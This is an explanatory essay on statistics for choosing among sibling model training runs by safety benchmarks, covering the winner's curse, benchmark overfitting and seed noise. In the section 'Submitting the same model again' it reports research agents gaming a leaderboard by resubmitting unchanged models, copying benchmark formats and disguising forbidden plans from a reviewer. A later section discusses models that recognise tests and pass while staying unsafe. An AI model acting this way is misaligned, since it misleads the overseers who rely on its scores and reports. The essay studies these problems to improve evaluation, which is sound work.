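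If all the runs answer the same number of items, they have the same w and the correction doesn't change their order. It can change the order when some runs have answered many more items than others, as in staged testing. With a τ of 2.12 points, a run that scores 96 percent on 50 items has a corrected score of 91.2, and a run that scores 94 percent on 800 items has a corrected score of 93.2, so the second is the better choice.

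*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) multiplies τ² by a separate factor for each candidate. This lets a few candidates lie far from the average, so the formula doesn't treat a real breakthrough as luck. That could matter for training runs when one configuration differs greatly from the rest.

In the simulations of *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compared several corrections, aggressive corrections to the winner's score could add more error than they removed. The winner's curse was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties, and correction helped in those cases. When one candidate was clearly ahead, the uncorrected score was often the most accurate. Sibling runs tested on a few hundred items are usually near-ties, so their scores are among those that most need correcting.

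A score from a retest on new items needs no correction formula, because the luck of the first test doesn't carry over. Some of it does if the final score reuses answers from the first test. If a finalist's 200 items include the 50 on which it won the first cut, a quarter of the lead it got by luck on those 50 stays in its final score. A developer who uses successive halving can reuse answers to decide which runs to drop, then report the winner's score from new items only.

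### Gains that stay on the benchmark

Suppose the developer has unlimited items, so luck plays no part. The runs' true safety varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each run also has an advantage or disadvantage specific to this benchmark, for instance because its training data resembled the benchmark's prompts, and this varies with a standard deviation of 6 points. The highest-scoring of 150 runs then beats the average score by about 17 points. By the same formula as before, with the benchmark-specific effect in place of luck, only a tenth of that lead, or 1.7 points, is a gain in safety. The safest of the 150 runs would be about 5.3 points safer than average.

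*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls this the overfitting tax. The more candidates a search ranks, the more likely the top one's proxy score overstates its quality. According to the paper, holding out some of the items doesn't always reveal the problem. In mathematics, for example, a system can raise its score by giving the most frequent answer, and this also works on the held-out items because they come from the same source.

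The developer therefore needs a different test, with different prompts and preferably a different format. How much of the winning run's lead remains on that test depends on the benchmark and on how the developer searched, so it has to be measured.

### Ten alignment failures and about 150 attempts at each

An Anthropic project from August 2026 comes close to this situation. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that make small open models safer. The project covered ten failures: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), compliance with jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

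For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results from it. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored the model and posted the result for all five agents to see. The searches produced 44 to 221 methods per failure, typically about 150.

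The evaluator scored each model on three to five benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues say averaged about 200 test examples each. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test examples. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed, so a rise from 60 to 80 percent closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. Closing 80, 50 and 20 percent of the gap on three benchmarks gave 43 percent, and a method that left any benchmark at or below its starting point scored zero. This made it harder to win through the quirks of one benchmark. Methods also had to pass a capability gate.

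Two further tests checked whether the gains were real. The first was a benchmark hidden from the agents, usually from another dataset or in another format. For prompt injection, this was InjecAgent, in which the model uses tools as an agent. The second was an audit of the model's behaviour in newly invented scenarios, run with a tool called Petri. Conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and the AI judge scored the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer.

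The best methods closed 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy and 96 percent for reward hacking, with the other failures in between. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, which would happen about one time in a thousand if those methods made no difference to safety. Chen and colleagues then chose, from the top three methods for each failure, the one that did best on the hidden benchmark, and audited it with Petri. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains also appeared on larger models.

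Once Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose among three methods, it was no longer an unbiased test of the chosen method. Petri was still an unbiased test, because they had not used it to make any choices in this part of the study.

So the search found real improvements, but an untrained model is easy to beat, and beating it doesn't show that the winner was the best of the 150. Chen and colleagues note that the winning score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. They make this point when comparing the agents with 28 human researchers, who each proposed ideas without seeing any scores.

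A rough calculation gives the size of the bias. If a method raises a model from 50 to 75 percent on a benchmark with 200 items, the standard error is about 3 points of the score, or 6 points of the gap. Combining four such benchmarks halves the error to 3 points of the gap. The best of 150 equally good methods would then appear to close about 8 points more of the gap than it does. This bias hardly affects the result for deception, where the winner closed 82 percent of the gap, but it could be a substantial part of the 26 percent for sycophancy.

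The graphs of the best score so far also don't show that later methods were better than earlier ones, because such graphs can only rise. On average, a search reached about 80 percent of its final score in the first quarter of its attempts. A search through 150 methods that had no effect and whose scores differed only by chance would give about the same result.

### Searching on a single benchmark

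To test how much the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt injection search with only one scored benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on it. They then tried the method on two benchmarks that the agents had not optimised for, both from Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks written by players of an online game. It closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and −11.9 percent on the other, meaning the model got worse.

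Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to the surface of one benchmark, but it also closed 69.4 percent of the gap on InjecAgent. What it learned evidently carried over to hidden instructions in an agent's tools but not to the attacks from the game Tensor Trust. A developer who had kept only InjecAgent as a hidden test would have seen almost perfect transfer and missed the failure on Tensor Trust.

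A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. The teams trained and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3 percent of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2 percent on JailbreakBench and 79.2 percent on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on the three measures it had not optimised, one of which was the share of harmless prompts the model answered. For each team, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

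When a search optimized heavily for only one of the three benchmarks, the progress didn't carry over to the other two, even though all three consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. This is the strongest evidence for the critics' view, though it comes from small models and from agents that could change the training method itself. A developer who varies only the learning rate and the data mixture has fewer ways to fit a single benchmark.

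### The ranking held at the bottom and blurred at the top

If the critics are right, a proxy will separate bad runs from decent ones but won't help distinguish among the top-ranked runs. Chen and colleagues checked this for two failures. They ranked all the methods that passed the capability gate and had a positive score, picked four from different places in the ranking, and audited each with 100 three-turn Petri conversations. The table gives the average audit scores.

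| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the 50th percentile | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner, about the 99th percentile | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came between the bottom of the leaderboard and the middle. For prompt injection, the median method made the model 6.2 points safer than the untrained model, and the winner made it 6.6 points safer. For deception, the winner did no better than the median method. The method at the 1st percentile made the model more deceptive than it was without training, although its benchmark score was slightly positive.

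The measurements are too noisy to show that the top half is tied. The 95 percent margins for the two leading deception methods were about 0.6 points each, so the winner could be anywhere from about 0.65 points safer than the median method to 1.1 points less safe. With only four methods per failure, Chen and colleagues present the pattern as a question. They suggest that the benchmarks may have a limit beyond which higher scores no longer improve behaviour in open conversation, or that the best methods may already be near the safest behaviour that such small models can reach with so little training. Or the gains may continue steadily but look flat on the scale of the graph.

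These explanations have different consequences for screening. If the small models had reached their limit, the top-ranked methods would all be about equally safe, and picking the wrong one would matter little. If the benchmarks had reached their limit, a safer method might be in the middle of the leaderboard, where a strict cut would discard it. Until someone audits more methods, the cautious course is to use the proxy to drop the bottom half and another test to choose among the rest.

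A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that methods with similar scores can differ a lot in an audit. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which an agent could train a method only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. For power seeking, the best surprising method and the best ordinary one both closed 41 percent of the gap on the benchmark, but the surprising one was far safer under Petri. For sycophancy, choosing by benchmark score would have picked the surprising method, which closed 34 percent of the gap against the ordinary method's 23 but did worse under Petri, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

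### Submitting the same model again

Some agents deliberately tried to exploit noise in the scoring. A monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model, which makes replication the rational move." Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky repeat of one that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

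The agent's reasoning was correct given the rules. If the leaderboard keeps the highest score, submitting the same model ten times raises its expected best score by about one and a half standard errors, without any further training. Chen and colleagues also count reporting the best of many random seeds as cheating, though developers may do this without considering it cheating. Training each configuration with three seeds and ranking configurations by their best seed favors those with erratic results. Averaging the repeats removes the incentive and makes the extra measurements useful.

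Other attempts targeted quirks of the proxy. In ten cases the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of these attempts reached the top three.

### When the audit is the score

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues used Petri as the target of the search instead of a final check. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training, by changing only the training data. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. The winning data set had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production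 procedure.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable. The 65 percent is the best of more than 50 attempts on the audit that guided the search, so it includes some luck and perhaps some fitting to the audit, while the released model was not a product of this search. This experiment also had no separate hidden test like the one in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures they measured and doesn't directly apply to alignment overall. The experiment shows that a short search can bring a strong model's audit scores close to those of full alignment training, but not that the model behaves as well outside the audit.

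### The case that selecting is far milder than training

Defenders of selection reply that choosing among finished runs optimizes for a test much less strongly than training a model to pass it. In their standard example, only one in ten training ideas produces an aligned model, and 90 percent of aligned models pass the test while 90 percent of misaligned models fail it. The test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would produce a misaligned model that passes.

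If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, training will probably make that small change. The misaligned models then learn to pass, so passing is no longer evidence of alignment, and the chance that the resulting model is aligned stays at about 10 percent. Suppose the developer instead leaves the test out of training and discards every model that fails it at the end. Of every 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so by Bayes' rule a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. The developer needs to train five or six models on average to get one that passes.

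Training on the test searches for weights that pass it, while selection only picks among weights that training produced for other reasons. Choosing one of N runs passes at most log₂ N bits of information from the test to the chosen model. For 150 runs that is 7.2 bits, about as much as the answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Training on the test can pass on information at each of thousands of updates.

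This limit means that if a flaw occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that the winner of N runs has it is at most N × p, however the developer picks the winner. For example, if a trick for passing the test arises by accident in one run in 10,000, the winner of 150 runs will have it at most 1.5 percent of the time.

In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved a sharper limit for choosing among a model's answers. Drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward shifts the distribution of answers by at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The same reasoning covers runs drawn independently from one recipe. For n = 150, the limit is 4.0 in natural units, or 5.8 bits.

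The same counting limits how far luck can mislead. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, start from a known theorem. If a search can end in at most M different models, and nobody fixed that list by looking at the n test items, then with probability 1 − δ every model's measured error rate is within

√(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

of its true error rate. With 200 items and δ = 0.05, the margin is 9.6 points for one model, 14.7 for 150 and 16.6 for 1,500. This is a worst case, and far larger than the typical luck in the earlier example, but it shows how slowly the danger grows with the number of runs.

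Bertran and colleagues use this to explain why gains on old machine-learning benchmarks mostly carry over to new test data, even though years of reuse ought to have made the results meaningless. They argue that successful recipes are short, so few different ones are possible. They had agents search for good models on eight datasets, compressed each winning recipe into a prompt of a few dozen tokens (words or pieces of words), and gave it to a new agent that had never seen the validation data used to score the search. Prompts of 32 tokens were largely enough to reproduce the results. One recipe for training a language model still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8.

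They also tried to make the explanation fail. They gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise their scores by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10 percent better than the result on new data. Those gains disappeared when a new agent rebuilt the model from a short prompt. This check flagged all of the exploiting checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the non-exploiting ones.

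A developer can use the same check in screening, since a configuration is already a short description. Retraining the winning configuration with a new seed and testing it on new items will show whether the configuration is good or the first run was lucky. The check can't detect a recipe that reliably fits the benchmark's quirks. The winning prompt-injection method in Anthropic's study still closed 70.9 percent of the gap after Chen and colleagues retrained it, but it still failed on Tensor Trust.

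The example with 10 percent aligned models also treats each run as a separate draw with a known chance of success, but sibling runs share a base model and most of their recipe, so they may all be aligned or all be misaligned. Suppose there is an even chance that 20 percent of the runs are aligned and an even chance that none are. The average is still 10 percent, and a first run that passes the test still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. But if ten runs fail and the eleventh passes, that chance is only about 19 percent, because ten failures suggest that the recipe produces no aligned models. A developer who keeps training until a run passes should therefore count the failures as evidence about the recipe.

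Training on a proxy makes it useless as a test, but it can still be the better choice because it may raise the share of models that are aligned. In the example, if training on the test raised that share from 10 to 60 percent, the developer would do better to train on it, even though passing it would no longer be evidence of alignment. The choice depends on how much training improves the models and how much it spoils the test, and developers rarely know either.

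### When later runs learn from earlier scores

The argument for selection depends on the developer training all the runs without reference to the test and then choosing once. Most developers work in rounds. They look at the scores, keep the data mixture that did best, change something else and test again on the same items. Choosing one of 150 runs in each of ten rounds conveys up to 72 bits of information, ten times as much as a single choice. The margin in Bertran and colleagues' theorem then grows from 2.9 points to 7.3 with 5,000 test items, and from 14.7 to 37 with 200.

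The protection against rare flaws weakens in the same way. A model might learn to pass the test without being safe only if its recipe has two changes, each of which occurs in one run in 100. A single batch of 150 runs would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of including a run with both. But if one change alone raises the score slightly, developers may select a run with that change in the first round and then find the other change in the second.

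Chen and colleagues' agents worked in this way, since each could see the scores of all earlier methods and build on their code. When the researchers removed the shared leaderboard from a search on sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1 percent of the gap instead of 23.3 percent. They treat this as only suggestive, because the difference is smaller than the usual variation between repeated searches. Their agents also received a separate result for each scored benchmark, which gives a search more information than one overall score would.

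Detailed feedback of that sort makes a benchmark easier to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) tested an attacker who tries to reach the top of a leaderboard without being the best on new data. It compared a leaderboard that shows only new records for the overall score with one that shows a submission's results on each task unless an earlier submission did better across the board. The second leaderboard consistently led to larger gaps between scores on reused and new data, and the attacker succeeded more often. The paper concludes that responding only to clear improvements protects a benchmark less than people have assumed. Its attacker was trying to cheat, so an honest developer's results would probably be less distorted.

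Giving less feedback seems to help, with little downside. In one version of their experiment, Bertran and colleagues told an agent only whether each new model beat the best so far. It did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are only about 14 million possible sequences of answers that end in the seventh improvement. That keeps the margin at 4.7 points on 5,000 items, compared with 2.4 for the first model.

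*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applied the idea to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and adopt a new version when it scores higher on a fixed benchmark. With existing evaluation methods, up to 20.7 percent of these adoptions were false, in that the new version was no better on the wider population of tasks. The paper's method, REUSE, strictly limits the feedback and sets its error budget to cover every path the search could have taken. It made no false adoptions, and its final agents were about as good as those from the best alternatives.

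A developer with sibling runs could copy this by letting an automatic system hold the safety items and report only which runs advance. The researchers would then choose the next configurations without seeing which prompts or categories each run failed. They would lose information they need to fix specific failures, so it makes sense to use separate items for diagnosis and selection.

### Runs that recognise the test

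Selection also fails if some models behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. In the example with 10 percent aligned models, the test was useful because 90 percent of misaligned models failed it. If half of the misaligned models recognised the test and always passed, 55 percent of misaligned models would pass. Only about 15 percent of the models that passed would then be aligned, down from 50 percent. The developer would not have trained any model to deceive the test, and would have no sign that the test had become less useful.

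In this case a larger search makes an unsafe winner more likely. Suppose one run in 100 produces a model that detects the test and gets a perfect score while remaining unsafe elsewhere, and no other run gets a perfect score. Such a model wins about 10 percent of the time among 10 runs and about 78 percent of the time among 150, so a few bits of selection pressure are enough to find a flaw this common. The limit of N × p gives no protection at 150 runs, because 150 × 0.01 is more than 1.

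The same can happen without test recognition. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had a language model write programs that find patterns in DNA, and compared agents that revised a program in a loop with independent attempts from which a simple procedure kept the best. As Smith compared more independent attempts, the true quality of the top-scoring program fell in one pool but not in another. So selection can wear out a proxy even without repeated rounds, but it doesn't always.

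Smith's other results suggest that repeated rounds may matter less in practice than in theory. Seven of the ten versions of the loop did no better than independent attempts by the same model, and on new data the best programs from the two approaches scored within 0.002 of each other. The loop apparently didn't improve much on the independent attempts or overfit more. However, writing programs for one problem in genetics is very different from safety training, and a program can't recognise a test as a model might.

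In Anthropic's experiment on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint, Chen and colleagues guarded against test recognition by rejecting any method that made the model more likely to show awareness of being evaluated. An AI judge rated the signs of awareness in the audit conversations, so the safeguard would miss a model that recognized the test but gave no sign of it.

A hidden benchmark doesn't help if it looks as much like a test as the scored ones. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6, gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. A developer could keep such a set only for the finalists, which would limit how many choices are made on it and how many researchers adjust their recipes to it.

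## Whether rankings across different models hold among sibling runs

The small subsets that reproduced full safety rankings in published work were tested on dozens of models from many developers, most of them far apart in safety. Sibling runs may have failure rates within a few points of each other, so the case for using small subsets on them depends on how well the subset rankings still match the full rankings when runs are that close.

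### How the spread between runs sets the correlation

Some of the variation in measured scores reflects real differences between runs, and some comes from the draw of items. Statisticians call the real share of the variation the reliability of the test:

reliability = V / (V + p(1 − p)/n)

Here V is the variance of the runs' true failure rates, p is their average and n is the number of items. The term p(1 − p)/n is the square of the standard error. The correlation between the measured and true rates is about the square root of the reliability.

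Suppose each run answers 100 items and runs fail 20 percent of items on average, so the standard error of each run's failure rate is 4 points. The table shows what happens as the runs' failure rates get closer together.

| Standard deviation of true failure rates | Reliability | Correlation with true rates | Items needed for a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.96 | 0.98 | 17 |
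| 10 points | 0.86 | 0.93 | 70 |
| 5 points | 0.61 | 0.78 | 270 |
| 2 points | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1,700 |
| 1 point | 0.06 | 0.24 | 6,800 |

The test is equally precise in every row, so a subset that ranks different developers' models almost perfectly can still rank sibling runs badly. Halving the spread quadruples the number of items a developer needs.

A correlation of 0.45 is still useful to a developer who plans to retest. Suppose 64 siblings have normally distributed failure rates with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 100-item test puts two randomly chosen siblings in the right order about 65 percent of the time, and the 16 best scorers include the safest run about two times in three. A developer who releases the top scorer without retesting gets a run that fails about 2 points less often than average, while the safest run fails almost 5 points less often.

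The small capability subsets that Yauney and colleagues tested were also poor at ranking models of similar ability, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports the same pattern for sparse autoencoders. These are tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and researchers compare variants of them on standard metrics. When all the variants shared one design, only 9 of 34 metrics had the same winner in all three repetitions of the training. According to the paper, one training run is generally enough to compare different designs, whose scores differ much more, but this was not checked with repeated runs.

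*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared models that were closer to siblings. They shared one architecture, but each was pretrained (taught to predict text) on one of 25 data mixtures. The paper tested whether a ranking of small versions of these models would hold for larger ones. For each capability benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between the best and worst models, and the noise in one model's score toward the end of its training. Neither number alone was a good predictor of how often the small models gave the right order, but the ratio of gap to noise correlated with it at 0.79. A developer can calculate the same ratio for a safety subset before relying on its ranking.

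### How far siblings spread

The spread depends on what the developer varies. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained the same image generator on seven collections of pictures that differed only in size and share of unsafe pictures. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6 percent when none of the training pictures were unsafe to 26.4 percent when 9.6 percent were. The seven models' rates have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. By the formula above, ranking such models on 100 prompts would give a correlation of about 0.65, and ranking them on the 4,000 prompts the paper used to compare saved versions would give about 0.98.

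Runs that differ only in their seed are closer together in safety than different models are. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 language models with one billion parameters, which other researchers had pretrained three times on each of 25 data collections. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 prompts that try to get around safety training, with 20 answers per prompt. The order of the examples in post-training contributed a standard deviation of 2.1 points to a model's average failure rate, close to the figure in the fourth row of the table.

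Some of the differences in safety scores among sibling runs may have nothing to do with safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on several harmless tasks. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter or word, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Such scores can differ widely between runs and stay consistent when measured again, so a subset of the evaluation would reproduce the full ranking even though both rankings would be wrong. A developer should check that a run still writes coherent answers before ranking it on safety.

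### Giving every run the same items

The reliability formula assumes that each run answers its own random sample of items. When all runs answer the same items, their shared difficulty cancels, as in the earlier comparisons. Error can still arise because an item may be particularly hard for one run, or because a run may answer differently if asked again. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate these two sources of error, but it tests trained game-playing agents on game maps rather than language models on test items.

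Testing runs on the same items shrinks the error term in the formula to (1 − r)p(1 − p)/n, where r is the correlation between two runs' results on single items. In the earlier example of two runs that failed 40 and 56 of the same 800 items, r was about 0.6. At that value, siblings with a spread of 2 points need about 680 items instead of 1,700 to reach a correlation of 0.9, and with 100 items the correlation is 0.62 instead of 0.45.

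The gain may be smaller for real sibling runs. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, two models with the same base but a different post-training order had nearly identical failure rates prompt by prompt, with a correlation of 0.984 after correcting for sampling noise. But a single answer is much noisier than a rate. Their breakdown of the noise implies that single answers from two such models would correlate at only about 0.4, which would reduce the 1,700 items to about 1,000. They sampled answers fairly randomly (at a temperature of 1), and this correlation would probably be higher if the models always chose the most likely next word.

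Nearly all of the remaining error in that case comes from chance in the individual answers, so asking each prompt several times reduces it almost as well as adding new prompts, at least for runs that differ only in their seed. This helps a developer whose suite has few prompts of the relevant kind, for instance because experts had to write them.

### Items chosen on other developers' models

A developer could use item response theory to choose the most informative items, but Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination are "specific to the evaluated model population" and should not be read as fixed properties of the items.

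An item that separates models from different developers well can be almost useless for ranking one developer's sibling runs, because item response theory (IRT) measures safety, θ, in units of the spread among the calibration models, which usually come from many developers. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of −1 on that scale. A model at θ = −2 passes it 12 percent of the time, and an average model passes it 88 percent of the time. If a developer's siblings all lie between 1.4 and 1.6, they pass it between 99.2 and 99.5 percent of the time. Even on an item with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 1.5, in the middle of the siblings' range, their pass rates would run only from 45 to 55 percent.

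Sibling runs may also differ in ways that models from different companies mostly don't. If a developer varies the training data to reduce flattery, items that distinguish strict companies' models from lenient ones may not detect the change at all.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offer some direct evidence on closely related models. Among 134 models, their 40-item test could tell apart all but 41 of the 8,911 pairs on at least one of eight benchmarks. Of those 41 pairs, 24 were successive versions or different sizes of a model from the same vendor, even though such pairs are presumably a small share of the total. Across all 41 pairs, the two models still gave different results on a median of 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 items. Some of those differences are probably chance, but with so many, two equally safe models could easily rank in either order, depending on the items a developer picks. Fonseca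 Rivera and colleagues say that each new setting needs its own calibration.

Chang and colleagues' results show which changes of setting matter most. The table gives the correlation across prompts between two models' failure rates, corrected for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Base model and safety data, with a different order of post-training examples | 0.98 |
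| Pretraining data and safety data, with separately pretrained base models | 0.81 |
| Safety data only | 0.78 |
| Base model only, with different safety data | 0.56 |

In the second row, pretraining a base model again on the same data changed which prompts the model failed almost as much as using different data did. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, the result was barely more like the original than a run with a new seed was. A subset tuned to one base model therefore needs checking whenever the base changes, such as between model generations, even if the recipe stays the same.

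The last row matters more for sibling runs, because developers looking for safer models often vary the safety data. Two runs that share a base but use different safety data can fail quite different prompts, so it is risky to build a fixed subset from the prompts that earlier runs failed. Suppose mixtures A and B fail equally often on the full suite, and the developer collects the prompts that runs with mixture A failed most. With a correlation of 0.56, those prompts will exceed average difficulty by only about half as much for runs with mixture B as for runs with mixture A. Mixture B will then look safer than mixture A on the subset only because the prompts were chosen from A's failures.

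A random subset, drawn without looking at any run's results, avoids this bias. A developer who chooses items instead should use results from runs with every mixture. Heineman and colleagues show that choosing can help even among closely related models. They ranked the subjects in MMLU by the ratio of spread to noise among their 25 data mixtures and kept the 16 with the highest ratios. These subjects predicted the order of the larger models 2.6 percentage points more often than the whole benchmark did, although the gain may be overstated if the same models were used both to choose the subjects and to test them.

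### No direct test among siblings

No published study seems to have measured how well a subset's safety ranking of sibling runs agrees with the full suite's ranking. Claims about siblings on both sides rest on calculations like the one above, on capability tests, or on models that are less alike than sibling runs.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment with a different kind of proxy. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm that reads a model's internal activity during fine-tuning to detect emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. On 468 saved versions of models not used to build the alarm, its output explained 83 percent of the variation in a safety score from 140 prompts. Its classification of models as dangerous or not matched the score's 96 percent of the time.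 This shows that a measurement that takes little compute can track safety within a family of fine-tuned models. But fine-tuning that produces misalignment can change a model a lot, so the result is weak evidence about runs whose safety scores differ by only a couple of points.

Chang and colleagues released a safety label for every model and prompt in their study, so anyone could draw random subsets of the prompts and compare the rankings. For runs that differ only in post-training seed, the formula predicts a correlation of roughly 0.5 on 100 prompts with one answer each. Their data would test this prediction only weakly, because at most six of the models share the same base model. A developer with 50 fully tested sibling runs could test it better than anyone working from public data.

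### Noise that more items can't remove

Even a perfect measurement of each run may give a poor ranking of configurations, because rerunning a configuration with another seed changes the result. If the effects are independent, they add up:

observed variance = configuration + seed + measurement

More items reduce only the last term.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two sets of ordinary instructions, repeated each fine-tuning with five seeds, and tested the results on the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes over the data fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. The models' answers were partly random in that test, so the nine-point range reflects chance in both training and answering. Chance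 in answering would typically spread five identical models over less than 5 points on 440 prompts, so it can't explain the whole range.

The larger effects in that study held across seeds. Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially in every case. The Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at a higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with a single seed could have concluded the opposite.

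Chang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts, which left a measurement error of only 0.15 points. Yet when they compared two pretraining data collections using one model from each, the result reversed the order of the six-model averages 23 percent of the time. A single model typically lay 3.4 points from the average for its data collection, and the standard deviation between collections was 3.5 points. With a different automatic judge, the collections differed by only 1.7 points, less than the variation from the post-training seed. The models were small, and part of the 3.4 points comes from pretraining the base model again, which sibling runs don't repeat.

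Seed noise can be large enough to hide the effects a team is trying to measure. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new training sets to raise the score on a Greek reasoning test. Then they retrained one configuration with two more seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider gap than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. Other measurements hardly moved. All three models reasoned in Greek almost every time, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. A developer therefore has to measure seed noise separately for each evaluation in the suite.

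The variation between seeds can also be small. Friedrich and colleagues trained three of their image generators again with a second seed, and the rates of unsafe output were within 0.4 points of the first runs, while the range between configurations was almost 10 points. One seed per configuration is enough when the differences between configurations are that much larger than the differences between seeds.

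Published safety comparisons often leave the size of seed noise unknown. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested emergent misalignment in 104 combinations of model and training data, with one seed each. It states that its uncertainty estimates cover variation in the test data but not the full variation between training runs.

Averages can also hide runs that fail outright. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained classifiers with 36 configurations and 59 seeds each, 2,124 runs in all. One configuration was meant to detect made-up answers. Most of its runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several were close to guessing. The average lay between the two groups, where almost no run scored. A configuration with a higher average can therefore fail more often than one with a lower average. Fifty-nine runs without a failure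 are just enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that a configuration fails less than 5 percent of the time, and few developers of large models can afford that many.

### Choosing a run or choosing a configuration

Seed noise is a problem only when the developer wants to know which configuration is better. A developer choosing a finished model to release doesn't need to know why it is safer. If run 17 behaves better than its siblings because of its random seed, that improvement is in its weights and will remain when the model is released.

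Suppose configurations and seeds each contribute a standard deviation of 2 points to the runs' true safety, and each run's score on 400 items has a standard error of 2 points. The measured scores then correlate at 0.82 with the runs' true safety, but at only 0.58 with the quality of the configurations. With unlimited items, these correlations would rise to 1 and 0.71.

Developers need to know how good a configuration is when they plan to train again, for example on a larger model, with fresh data, or in the next round of a search. They also need to know this to learn which change helped. A developer who picks the best of 100 single-seed runs and adopts its settings for future work is treating a ranking of runs as a ranking of configurations.

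### Dividing a budget between seeds and items

To estimate how good a configuration is, the developer can train it with s seeds and test each run on n items. The variance of the average score is about

σ²(seed)/s + σ²(item)/(s × n)

where σ(seed) is the standard deviation between seeds and σ(item) is the standard deviation of one result on one item, about 40 points at a 20 percent failure rate. More seeds reduce both terms, while more items reduce only the second. With a seed effect of 2 points, the standard errors are as follows.

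| Seeds | Items per run | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2.3 points |
| 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 400 | 1,200 | 1.6 points |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 1.3 points |

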